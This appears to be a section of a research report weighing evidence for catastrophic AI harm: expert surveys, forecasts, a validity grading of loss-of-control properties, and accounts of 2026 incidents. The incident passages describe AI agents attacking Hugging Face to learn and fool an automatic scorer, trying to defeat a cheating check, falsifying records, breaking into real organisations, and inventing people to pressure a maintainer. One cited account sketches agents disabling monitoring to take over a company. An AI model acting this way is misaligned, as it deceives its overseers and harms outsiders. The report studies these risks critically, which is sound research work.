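Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant to this report.

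| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | above 5% | 5% to 10% |

The 17% for AI pursuing its own goals is the sum of the 9% that remained and the 8-point reduction that Saeri and colleagues report. The 17% for environmental harm comes from the trade publication PPC Land. The range for loss of human agency follows from its absence from the five risks that stayed above 10%.

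The order of the top few risks is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap a great deal.

None of these figures is an estimate of harm from a misaligned superintelligence. The experts used the MIT database's definitions, so "dangerous capabilities" included harm from misuse and accidents as well as misalignment, and "environmental harm" meant the footprint of data centres and hardware. The entry for AI pursuing its own goals includes systems much weaker than a superintelligence. The forecasts also stop in 2030, so they cover superintelligence only to the extent that the experts expected it by then.

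The experts who commented on AI pursuing its own goals understood the subject differently. One expected AI systems to complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own by 2030, which could make sustained attacks on critical infrastructure possible. Others thought that current designs had no goals of their own and that any harm would come from values people had built into them.

### What counted as catastrophic

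The catastrophic level covers harms that cause more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. For harms that are hard to count, the scale uses descriptions such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state".

This level covers an enormous range. It includes disasters on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion by Carlsmith's figures, and also an "existential threat to humanity." An expert who gives a risk a 17% chance of catastrophe might mean a 17% chance of very expensive fraud and almost no chance of extinction.

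The descriptions don't always match the numbers either. The entry for financial loss starts with "economic collapse", but the world economy could absorb a loss of $100 billion without collapsing. An expert who relied on the description would probably give a lower probability than one who relied on the number.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. During testing, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

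Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same threshold, so even those who gave the same probability may have had different events in mind. When asked about dangerous capabilities, one expert might have pictured a cyberattack that closes ports for a month, another an engineered disease, and a third an AI system that nobody can shut down. The experts could read one another's reasons between rounds, but they didn't have to agree on a mechanism. The average therefore combines probabilities of different events, so a high average doesn't show that any one mechanism is likely.

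An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 10% and one says 80%, the average is 17%, which none of them said. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about some risks, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, because there is no historical record to guide an estimate.

### Why the figures can't be added together

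In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, the researchers say that readers should not combine the probabilities into one figure. The reason is easy to see from the 18 risks that reached 10%. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

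But the risks overlap. Suppose a company rushes out an AI system under pressure from competitors, regulators fail to stop it, and criminals use it for a devastating cyberattack. This one catastrophe could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. In the extreme case where all 18 figures described the same event, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 10%. We can't tell from the study where the actual chance falls between these two figures, or even whether it does.

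The effect of mitigations is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert might have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a strict licensing law. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 points for competitive dynamics and about 5 for environmental harm. This might mean that competition is easier to control, but the study can't rule out other explanations, such as measures already under way.

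For another question in the same study, all the experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Power centralization followed with 23.5%. This ranking differed from the one for severity, where overreliance on AI, eighth among the experts' concerns, came only twentieth.

Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no established forecasting record. Some volunteered for the study, and all rated risks in their own fields, which they may take more seriously than other people do. Saeri and colleagues add that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude,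 which means that where the experts give 15%, a platform could give anything from 1.5% to 100%.

### The 2020 survey of scenarios

An older survey asked the other question. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option, "other":

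- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence".
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
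- AI makes a war between humans possible or much worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.

The median answers for the five scenarios were almost the same, between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. But the researchers did not agree that the scenarios were equally likely. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and each scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher.

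Strong but conflicting opinions can produce an even result when they are combined. Suppose three researchers consider three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The average for every scenario is 33% and the median is 10%, although each researcher thinks one scenario is eight times as likely as either of the others. The medians add up to only 30%, because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up to 100%.

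Lack of knowledge may explain part of the even spread. Someone with no idea how to choose among six options might give each about 17%, and the five scenarios each averaged between 15% and 18%. On a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain"), the researchers' median confidence was 2. If many of them were close to guessing, the result depended partly on how the survey divided the possibilities. Splitting misuse into terrorism and crime, for example, might have increased its total share.

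The high median for "other" matters more to anyone compiling a harm list. The researchers thought the five best-known scenarios left out a good deal, and most of the alternatives they described in their comments had no published account.

Another problem is that the survey defined a catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. The designers intended to include such cases but later accepted that the instructions were unclear. Some researchers may therefore have counted disasters that AI could have prevented as well as those it caused.

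More than two-thirds of the researchers had become less convinced by the "Superintelligence" scenario since they entered the field. The survey's designers thought this might be because other scenarios had come to seem likely to happen first, rather than because researchers had found a flaw in the argument. The answers are six years old, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think today.

### Forecasts of extinction

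In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, subject experts and others read background material, debated with one another, and then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by various dates. The table gives their median estimates.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

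Saeri and colleagues give the tournament's estimate for this century as roughly 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between the AI experts' 0.02% for 2030 and the Delphi study's 17% for AI pursuing its own goals. The tournament's definition required almost everyone to die, while the Delphi study's required a loss of $100 billion. The tournament also covered catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, and Saeri and colleagues cite its estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for these by 2030.

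People within each group also disagreed. Even excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, so the median of 0.38% doesn't show that most superforecasters believe something close to it.

The wording of a question can affect the answer as much as the choice of who answers it. The organisers tested this by asking members of the public how likely extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but below 1 in 10 million among others who answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events for reference. Experts may be less easily influenced, but they also have no past cases of human extinction on which to base their estimates.

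Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a few years and rarely involved tiny probabilities. Researchers can test their 75% forecasts by checking whether about three in four come true, but testing their one-in-a-million forecasts the same way would take millions of forecasts.

The organisers published an article about the tournament in a forecasting journal in 2025, but the forecasts date from 2022. The superforecasters doubted then that anyone would build AGI by 2050, and those who have since changed their minds might now give a higher probability of extinction.

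### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. Their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, with no goals of its own, that people could always switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control and develop a drive to preserve itself.

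These views could lead experts to give different answers about the same harm. An expert who thinks of AI as a tool will probably look for a person who misuses it, while one who thinks of it as an agent will consider what the system might do by itself.

Of the experts surveyed, 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. The two groups therefore disagree about whether the human response would fail, which is one of the assumptions an extinction scenario depends on. But the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported Field's work.

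Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. He found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Experts who knew more about the concept were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

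Worry about AI could also lead people to read about its risks, rather than result from that reading. Field gave each expert one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no clear change in opinion. A short text is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that hearing the arguments is enough to persuade sceptics.

About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. This could have inflated the share of respondents, 77%, who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey also found that 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts held both opinions, which is consistent because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to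 work on it.

### What expert judgement can settle

The surveys described here show that many experts take catastrophic harm from AI seriously, and that in 2020 they did not agree on which scenario was most likely. The surveys can't show how often such catastrophes happen, because no AI system has ever caused human extinction or permanently disempowered humanity.

Waiting for the forecasts to expire won't help much. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 17% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%, and we start out thinking that each is equally likely to have the right figure. If no catastrophe happens, the first expert had expected this outcome with a probability of 83% and the second with 99%. The chance that the first expert was right falls only from 50% to about 46%:

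0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.99) ≈ 0.46

Smaller harms would be a better test because they happen more often. The Delphi experts also gave probabilities for "substantial" harm, which includes events that kill up to 99 people or cost between $1 million and $100 million. By the end of 2030, researchers could compare those forecasts with what happened, although they would have to decide which harms AI had caused. Experts who greatly overestimated the smaller harms would deserve less trust about the larger ones. Accurate forecasts would increase trust by a smaller amount, because a takeover by a superintelligence would depend on steps that ordinary accidents don't involve.

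Experts can also judge a single step towards a catastrophe better than the whole catastrophe. An engineer who runs a data centre may have no useful opinion about the chance of extinction by 2100, but she can probably say how long her staff would take to notice that an AI system had ignored an order to shut down. Other engineers could check her answer with a drill.

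## Grading the evidence behind a scenario

Researchers have tested several steps that could lead to a loss of control, but the tests vary greatly in quality. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 of these studies to reach their overall verdict of "weakly plausible", which isn't a probability.

### Eight properties and three kinds of validity

Uuk and colleagues first searched published threat models for the properties an AI system would need in order to escape control. They found eight:

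- Agency: it makes plans and carries them out by itself.
- Autonomous replication: it copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it learns the wrong goal from its training, as the coin-collecting agent did.
- Persuasion: it changes people's minds.
- Reward hacking: it exploits flaws in how its developers score it.
- Self-preservation: it resists being shut down.
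- Situational awareness: it knows what it is and can tell a test from real use.
- Strategic deception: it creates false beliefs in others to get a result it is aiming for.

They call these properties necessary, which seems too strong for some of them. Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation are two ways training can go wrong, and either would be enough. A system that already ran a government's computers might not need to copy itself.

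They then judged how valid each study was. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an earlier edition of the research agenda, defines validity as how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Uuk and colleagues divide it into three kinds.

Construct validity is whether a study measures the right property. In one study, models seemed to detect that researchers were testing them, but they may only have recognised public test questions from their training data. Content validity is whether a study covers the whole property. The self-preservation studies placed models in an immediate crisis, but didn't check whether a model would hide its abilities or gather resources long before anyone tried to switch it off. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test. In one of these studies, the model could protect its goal only by doing harm, and real situations usually offer more choices.

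### From scores to a label

Three team members scored each study on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments and 75 scores. The table shows how the scores determine the label.

| Scores for the three kinds of validity | Study supports the property | Study counts against it |
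|---|---|---|
| At least two reasonable, none insufficient | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly caution, none insufficient | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any insufficient | Speculative | Speculative |

The studies' labels then determine the property's label. A property is "highly plausible" if at least one study has that label and no study is even weakly against it. It is "weakly plausible" if that is the best label any study has and most of the evidence agrees. It is "speculative" if every study is speculative, or if the studies are about evenly split. The rules for "implausible" mirror these.

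Autonomous replication is a simple example because only two studies cover it. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Black and colleagues (2025) tested the separate skills that replication requires and found that models still fell short.

| Study | Construct | Content | External | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Reasonable (3 of 3 raters) | Caution (2 of 3) | Caution (3 of 3) | Weakly plausible |
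| Black and colleagues | Reasonable (2 of 3) | Caution (2 of 3) | Caution (3 of 3) | Weakly implausible |

The two studies have the same scores but opposite findings, so replication is speculative. For each study, one rater considered the content validity insufficient, and a second such vote on either could have changed the result. A second vote against Black's study would have made that study speculative and left Pan's unopposed, so replication would have been weakly plausible. A second vote against Pan's study instead would have made replication weakly implausible.

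The label "speculative" also doesn't show why the evidence is inconclusive. Here it applies because two usable studies disagree, but it could apply to another property because every study was too flawed to use.

### What the grades were

Because raters can reasonably disagree, Uuk and colleagues also estimated which labels a stricter or more lenient rater would give.

| Property | Assessments for and against | Label | Stricter rater | More lenient rater |
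|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 and 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
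| Self-preservation | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. One study of reward hacking is an example of weakly plausible evidence. Researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then went further than anything in their training and rewrote the program that calculated their reward. They did this less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. The study shows that models can generalise from small cheats to serious ones, but not that they would do so without this unusual training.

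Strategic deception has the most evidence and is the only property that stays weakly plausible under stricter scoring. But most of the studies strongly guided the model toward deception, for example by telling it to pursue a goal that honesty would obstruct.

The result for situational awareness is the least stable. The highest-scoring of the 19 studies found that models failed tests of it, while two studies rated weakly plausible found signs of it. A stricter rater would reach a more confident conclusion, probably because the two positive studies would drop to speculative, leaving nothing to offset the strong negative one.

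### How much weight the grades can bear

All three raters gave the same score in 45 of the 75 cases, and two of the three agreed in another 29. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose "caution" 79% of the time and would often have agreed by chance. On average, two raters agreed in about 73% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 64%. A standard measure called kappa compares their improvement on chance with the largest improvement possible:

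(0.729 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24

Uuk and colleagues call this fair agreement. They point out that kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, and that a measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. They also used AI models to look for flaws in the studies. The raters didn't always score before seeing the results, which may have made their scores more alike.

The studies were chosen partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. The grades are weak even though this selection probably favours evidence that the properties exist. However, the studies tested systems released up to mid-2025, so the grades are already out of date.

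Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight grades into a grade for loss of control, because nobody has shown how the properties work together. "Weakly plausible" is only their summary of the separate results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, do propose a rule for combining properties. They measure a model's misaligned motives (M), its ability to do harm (C) and its ability to evade monitoring (E), and multiply the three:

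score = M × C × E

Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for one can offset high values for the others. To use invented numbers, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion scores 0.064, the same as a model with 0.4 for each. Multiplying makes sense if loss of control requires all three factors.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 13 models in 400 simulated cases, where a model failed if it completed a harmful objective without a monitoring program detecting it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. Across individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score explained only about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The researchers built each scenario by combining a motive, a capability and a form of evasion, the same components that make up the score. The result shows that small tests can predict behaviour in larger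 tests, but not that either can predict a real loss of control.

Uuk and colleagues also left out cases in which people hand over control voluntarily, so the grades don't apply to gradual disempowerment.

### What nobody can responsibly test

Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research can't achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic way to find out whether an AI could spread too widely to be recalled would be to let it try on the open internet, but if it succeeded, the test would have caused the disaster researchers wanted to assess. Researchers can test parts of the process in a closed network, but they don't know whether a system that can do each part could do the whole.

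The evidence for such a scenario might therefore stay weak until it happened. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't expect the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. Bad medical advice from a chatbot, for example, is much easier to study, because researchers can check thousands of answers without endangering anyone.

A scenario may have a weak grade because it is too dangerous to test, so a weak grade isn't necessarily reassuring. But the danger of testing a scenario isn't evidence that the scenario is realistic, and anyone could use the same argument to defend a far-fetched claim. Researchers can still test the safeguards, for instance by checking whether monitors notice forbidden behaviour and whether a shutdown order works.

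### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026, AI agents taking part in cybersecurity tests acted against real organisations. Although nobody designed these events as experiments, they provide evidence that laboratory tests couldn't produce.

The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to communicate in July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check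 for cheating that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six such runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. One model realised that its target was real and continued. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided that it wasn't, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was simulated. A third stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

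The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists 19 unauthorised actions that its agents took between July 25 and 28, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a software maintainer to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

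The incidents bear on six of the eight properties.

| Property | What happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared out work on projects that lasted days | Whether they could keep going without a company's computers |
| Reward hacking | They tried to fool the scorer | How often agents do this when the task is possible |
| Strategic deception | Some falsified records of their actions, and AISI's agent invented people | Whether an agent would hide a long-term goal from its developers |
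| Situational awareness | Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real | How reliably newer models can tell |
| Persuasion | The software maintainer refused | Whether a less careful person would have agreed |
| Self-preservation | Some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group | Whether a group of agents would protect itself |

The events add little evidence about goal misgeneralisation or autonomous replication. Anthropic found no case in which a model copied itself out of its test or pursued a goal of its own. It describes the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it has an interest in that conclusion. METR's investigation didn't cover whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

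One real case shows that something can happen, but not how often. Ten of AISI's 122 runs (8%) included unauthorised actions, while 0.004% of the runs Anthropic reviewed included a break-in. The two organisations counted different things under different conditions, and neither figure applies to ordinary use, where models normally have safety filters and nobody has asked them to break into anything.

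This distinction also exposes a weakness in the grading system. Of AISI's 19 actions, 17 came from one model, and all occurred in one evaluation. Under the rules Uuk and colleagues use, a strict rater could score such narrow evidence as insufficient for external validity and label it speculative, even though it involved a real person. That label would be fair for the claim that AI agents often deceive strangers, but unfair for the claim that they are able to.

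Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a bolder conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that, compared with known cases of cheating six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In her account of how the rest might happen, agents keep running secretly inside an AI company and disable its monitoring. They recruit newer models and make sure these serve the group. The company hands over more and more of its work to them, until they control the company and governments and armies depend on its products.

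Cotra's account has more steps than most entries on harm lists, but the July attack is evidence only for the early steps. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and most of the activity ended when their runs did. A lasting takeover would require goals that continued after the test. One reader suggested, perhaps rightly, that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because agents with longer tasks could have the same reason to hide longer.

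The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for the first two of the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki want explained separately, since a failure occurred and spread from one agent to hundreds. Containment failed for a time, but Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after the attack began. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody lost the ability to recover, and these incidents fell far short of the deaths, ruined ecosystems and permanent loss of power on the lists.

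### History as evidence

Writers also support scenarios with past events. An essay from January 2026, written with extensive help from AI, describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with precedents. For example, it cites the British colonisation of Australia and the Spanish conquests in the Americas to show that a more capable group can take control of a larger one. To support instrumental convergence, it notes that revolutionaries with very different ideals have all tried to control the police, the courts and the press.

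Analysts can ask the same questions about these precedents as about an experiment. The revolutionaries had different goals, but they were all human, so their behaviour might reflect a human desire for power instead of a strategy that suits almost any goal. This is a problem of construct validity, because the examples fit both explanations.

The conquest of the Inca Empire is a more detailed test. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the emperor Atahualpa, who ruled millions of people. The essay argues that a superintelligence could likewise take over a much larger society by seizing a few positions of control.

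Part of this comparison applies to AI. The Inca state depended heavily on one man's orders, so his captors could use the state against itself, and a country that ran its ministries through a few AI systems might have a similar weakness. The Spaniards also gained allies among the empire's enemies, and an AI could try to do the same with rival companies or states.

Other parts of the example don't apply to AI. The empire was already suffering from epidemics and a civil war, neither of which Pizarro had planned. His men arrived with horses and steel weapons, and more soldiers followed by sea, whereas an AI would start on computers that people owned and could switch off. The Spaniards also came to conquer, so the example doesn't help explain why an AI would develop that goal.

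The essay also lists only successful conquests, which shows that a small force can win but not how often it does. In 1528 another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons, and only four of them survived. They found no emperor to capture and no central government to take over.

The Spanish conquest of Peru is better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction. The Spaniards wanted workers for their farms and silver mines, and although huge numbers of people died, millions of the conquered people's descendants live in the Andes today. The conquest isn't evidence that disempowerment would be permanent, because Spanish rule ended after about three centuries.

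## Why mechanisms are missing, and how analysts supply them

Many harm lists leave out the steps between an AI system's first action and the harm, and evidence can't support a step until someone has described it. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin writes that arguments for a sudden loss of control typically "do not spell out the concrete physical pathways" to catastrophe. In these arguments, catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. Critch and Tsimerman answer the question "But how?" with stories of mass killing. They think the public needs some shared understanding of how such killing could happen before it can prevent it.

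There are several possible reasons for the gap. Some justify leaving certain things out, while others only explain why nobody has put them in.

### The moves of a stronger mind

In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent opponent will do. If he could predict every move the chess champion Garry Kasparov would make, he could play those moves himself and be just as good. But he could predict that Kasparov would beat a much weaker player. By the same reasoning, people could expect to lose to a hostile superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

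This is right about the exact moves, but our confidence in Kasparov comes from his record. Chess federations turn past results into ratings. If a win is worth one point and a draw half a point, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score this much per game:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. Statisticians can check the formula against a huge number of games, but nobody has a record of games between humanity and a superintelligence.

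Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and a knight can't checkmate a lone king, however well she plays, and anyone who knows the rules can work this out without predicting her moves. An analyst can likewise ask what any plan for killing everyone would require. RAND's team did this when it listed four things an AI would need.

The prediction also assumes that Kasparov wants to win. Skill can serve other goals, as in Carlsmith's example of a program that aims to lose at chess. So even if we knew that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, we would need to know what those goals were to predict whether humans would go extinct or live comfortably but have no power.

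Analysts can therefore reasonably leave out the exact method, since it is unpredictable, but they should still state the conditions that every method has to meet, such as a supply of electricity that doesn't depend on the victims.

### What detail does to a story

Another reason is that an author who wants to be right might prefer to say as little as possible. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen alone, so each added detail can only lower a story's probability or leave it unchanged.

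Readers often find a scenario more probable when it includes more detail, even though adding detail cannot make it more probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983.

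The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Respondents rated the more detailed forecast more than three times as likely, even though it cannot come true unless the shorter one does too. A similar question about oil produced a smaller gap, with averages of 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

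The invasion probably made the forecast more convincing because it gave the two powers a reason to break off relations. But the experiment doesn't show which group made the mistake. The people who read about the invasion may have overestimated its probability, or the people who didn't may have failed to think of anything that could cause a suspension.

The amount of detail in a harm list can distort readers' probability estimates. A vivid story about an AI that bribes an engineer may seem more likely than "loss of control", even though that phrase covers the story and many others. Readers who see only the phrase may give it too low a probability because no cause comes to mind.

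However, an added detail makes a harm less likely only if the harm could happen without it. Suppose a list says that an AI will empty a bank's accounts. Adding that this happens in Lisbon on a Tuesday makes the story less probable. Adding that the AI first gets access to the bank's records leaves the probability the same, because nobody can empty the accounts without that access.

The rule about added detail is therefore a good reason to leave out decoration, but not to leave out necessary steps.

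### Methods too dangerous to publish

Some authors might know how an AI could kill many people but keep it to themselves because a terrorist could use the same method. This is a strong reason to withhold instructions but a weak one to withhold the causal steps, which authors can usually describe without helping anyone carry out an attack. In Chin's account of a biological attack, for example, a malicious person uses a design tool to design, produce and release a dangerous agent. A reader learns where governments could intervene but not how to make the agent. Sienicki and Sienicki call their analysis "non-operational" because they examine how harm spreads and how barriers fail without developing methods.

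Secrecy also leaves readers unable to tell whether an author is withholding a mechanism or doesn't have one. A few reviewers with security clearance could read the withheld part and publish a judgement on whether it is coherent. Most harms on the lists don't require secrecy, because explaining how they might happen wouldn't make anyone more dangerous. For example, an author can safely describe how a ministry might lose the staff who could run it without AI.

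### Prevention, copying and embarrassment

Chin attributes the shortage of scenarios to researchers' goals. They mostly want to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, or to make sure it is aligned if someone does. If people could do nothing after a misaligned superintelligence appeared, it wouldn't matter much what it did next.

That is a sensible way to divide limited research time, but the argument for it is circular. Researchers can know that later barriers are useless only after tracing the later steps and finding no place for one. Chin himself concludes that measures early in the chain are necessary but not enough.

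Copying also helps explain the gap. Chin notes that some classifications of AI risk draw on earlier ones, and the MIT repository's spreadsheet reproduces the wording of its sources. A new list can easily include a phrase such as "loss of human control", but not the ten pages of argument behind it. After several rounds of copying, a harm may appear in dozens of documents and look well established even though only one author ever argued for it. This is a reason to look up the original source, but it doesn't justify leaving out the steps.

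Mechanisms may also be missing for a social reason. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that people who privately find an extinction scenario reasonable may hesitate to raise it because they fear it will sound fantastical. A writer can more comfortably say "catastrophic outcomes" in a meeting than describe drones hunting for survivors.

A sceptic would say that some mechanisms are missing because they don't exist. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found few concrete scenarios that end in extinction. It suggests that writers may struggle to describe such scenarios clearly because so much is unknown, or that there may not be many ways to reach that outcome. A list entry that only names a harm doesn't help a reader decide between these explanations.

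### Whether anyone can test a claim without a mechanism

Critics of extinction warnings object that nobody can test a claim that has no mechanism. If someone says only that a superintelligence will somehow end humanity, nothing that happens before then can count against the claim, whether it is a year without a disaster or a year of minor accidents. Chin complains more mildly that people mostly describe the risk of extinction in vague terms, without empirical evidence.

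One reply is that a claim can be well supported before anyone knows the mechanism. In the 1950s, researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing thousands of smokers with people who didn't smoke, although nobody could yet explain how smoke damaged cells. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, so the argument that it could happen has to rest on a mechanism instead of statistics.

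Defenders have a better reply when they say that the early premises can be tested. Researchers can check whether training produces goals that developers didn't intend, or whether systems resist shutdown, and the results could strengthen or weaken the case that AI would cause extinction. This answers the charge that the whole argument is untestable, but it doesn't help with the later steps. An experiment on resistance to shutdown can't show whether an AI could power its data centres after killing the people who run the power stations.

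A mechanism gives people more things to check, many of them early. For instance, if a scenario requires electricity companies to lose the ability to work without AI, an inspector can find out this year whether that is happening. If the companies keep that ability for twenty years, the scenario becomes less plausible, even if the general claim does not.

### Chains of hazard, event and consequence

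Chin supplies missing steps with a method from safety engineering that links a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event (a change in circumstances) and a consequence (the outcome). For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it builds biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. He took this chain from a work of fiction and accepts that some readers may find it unrealistic.

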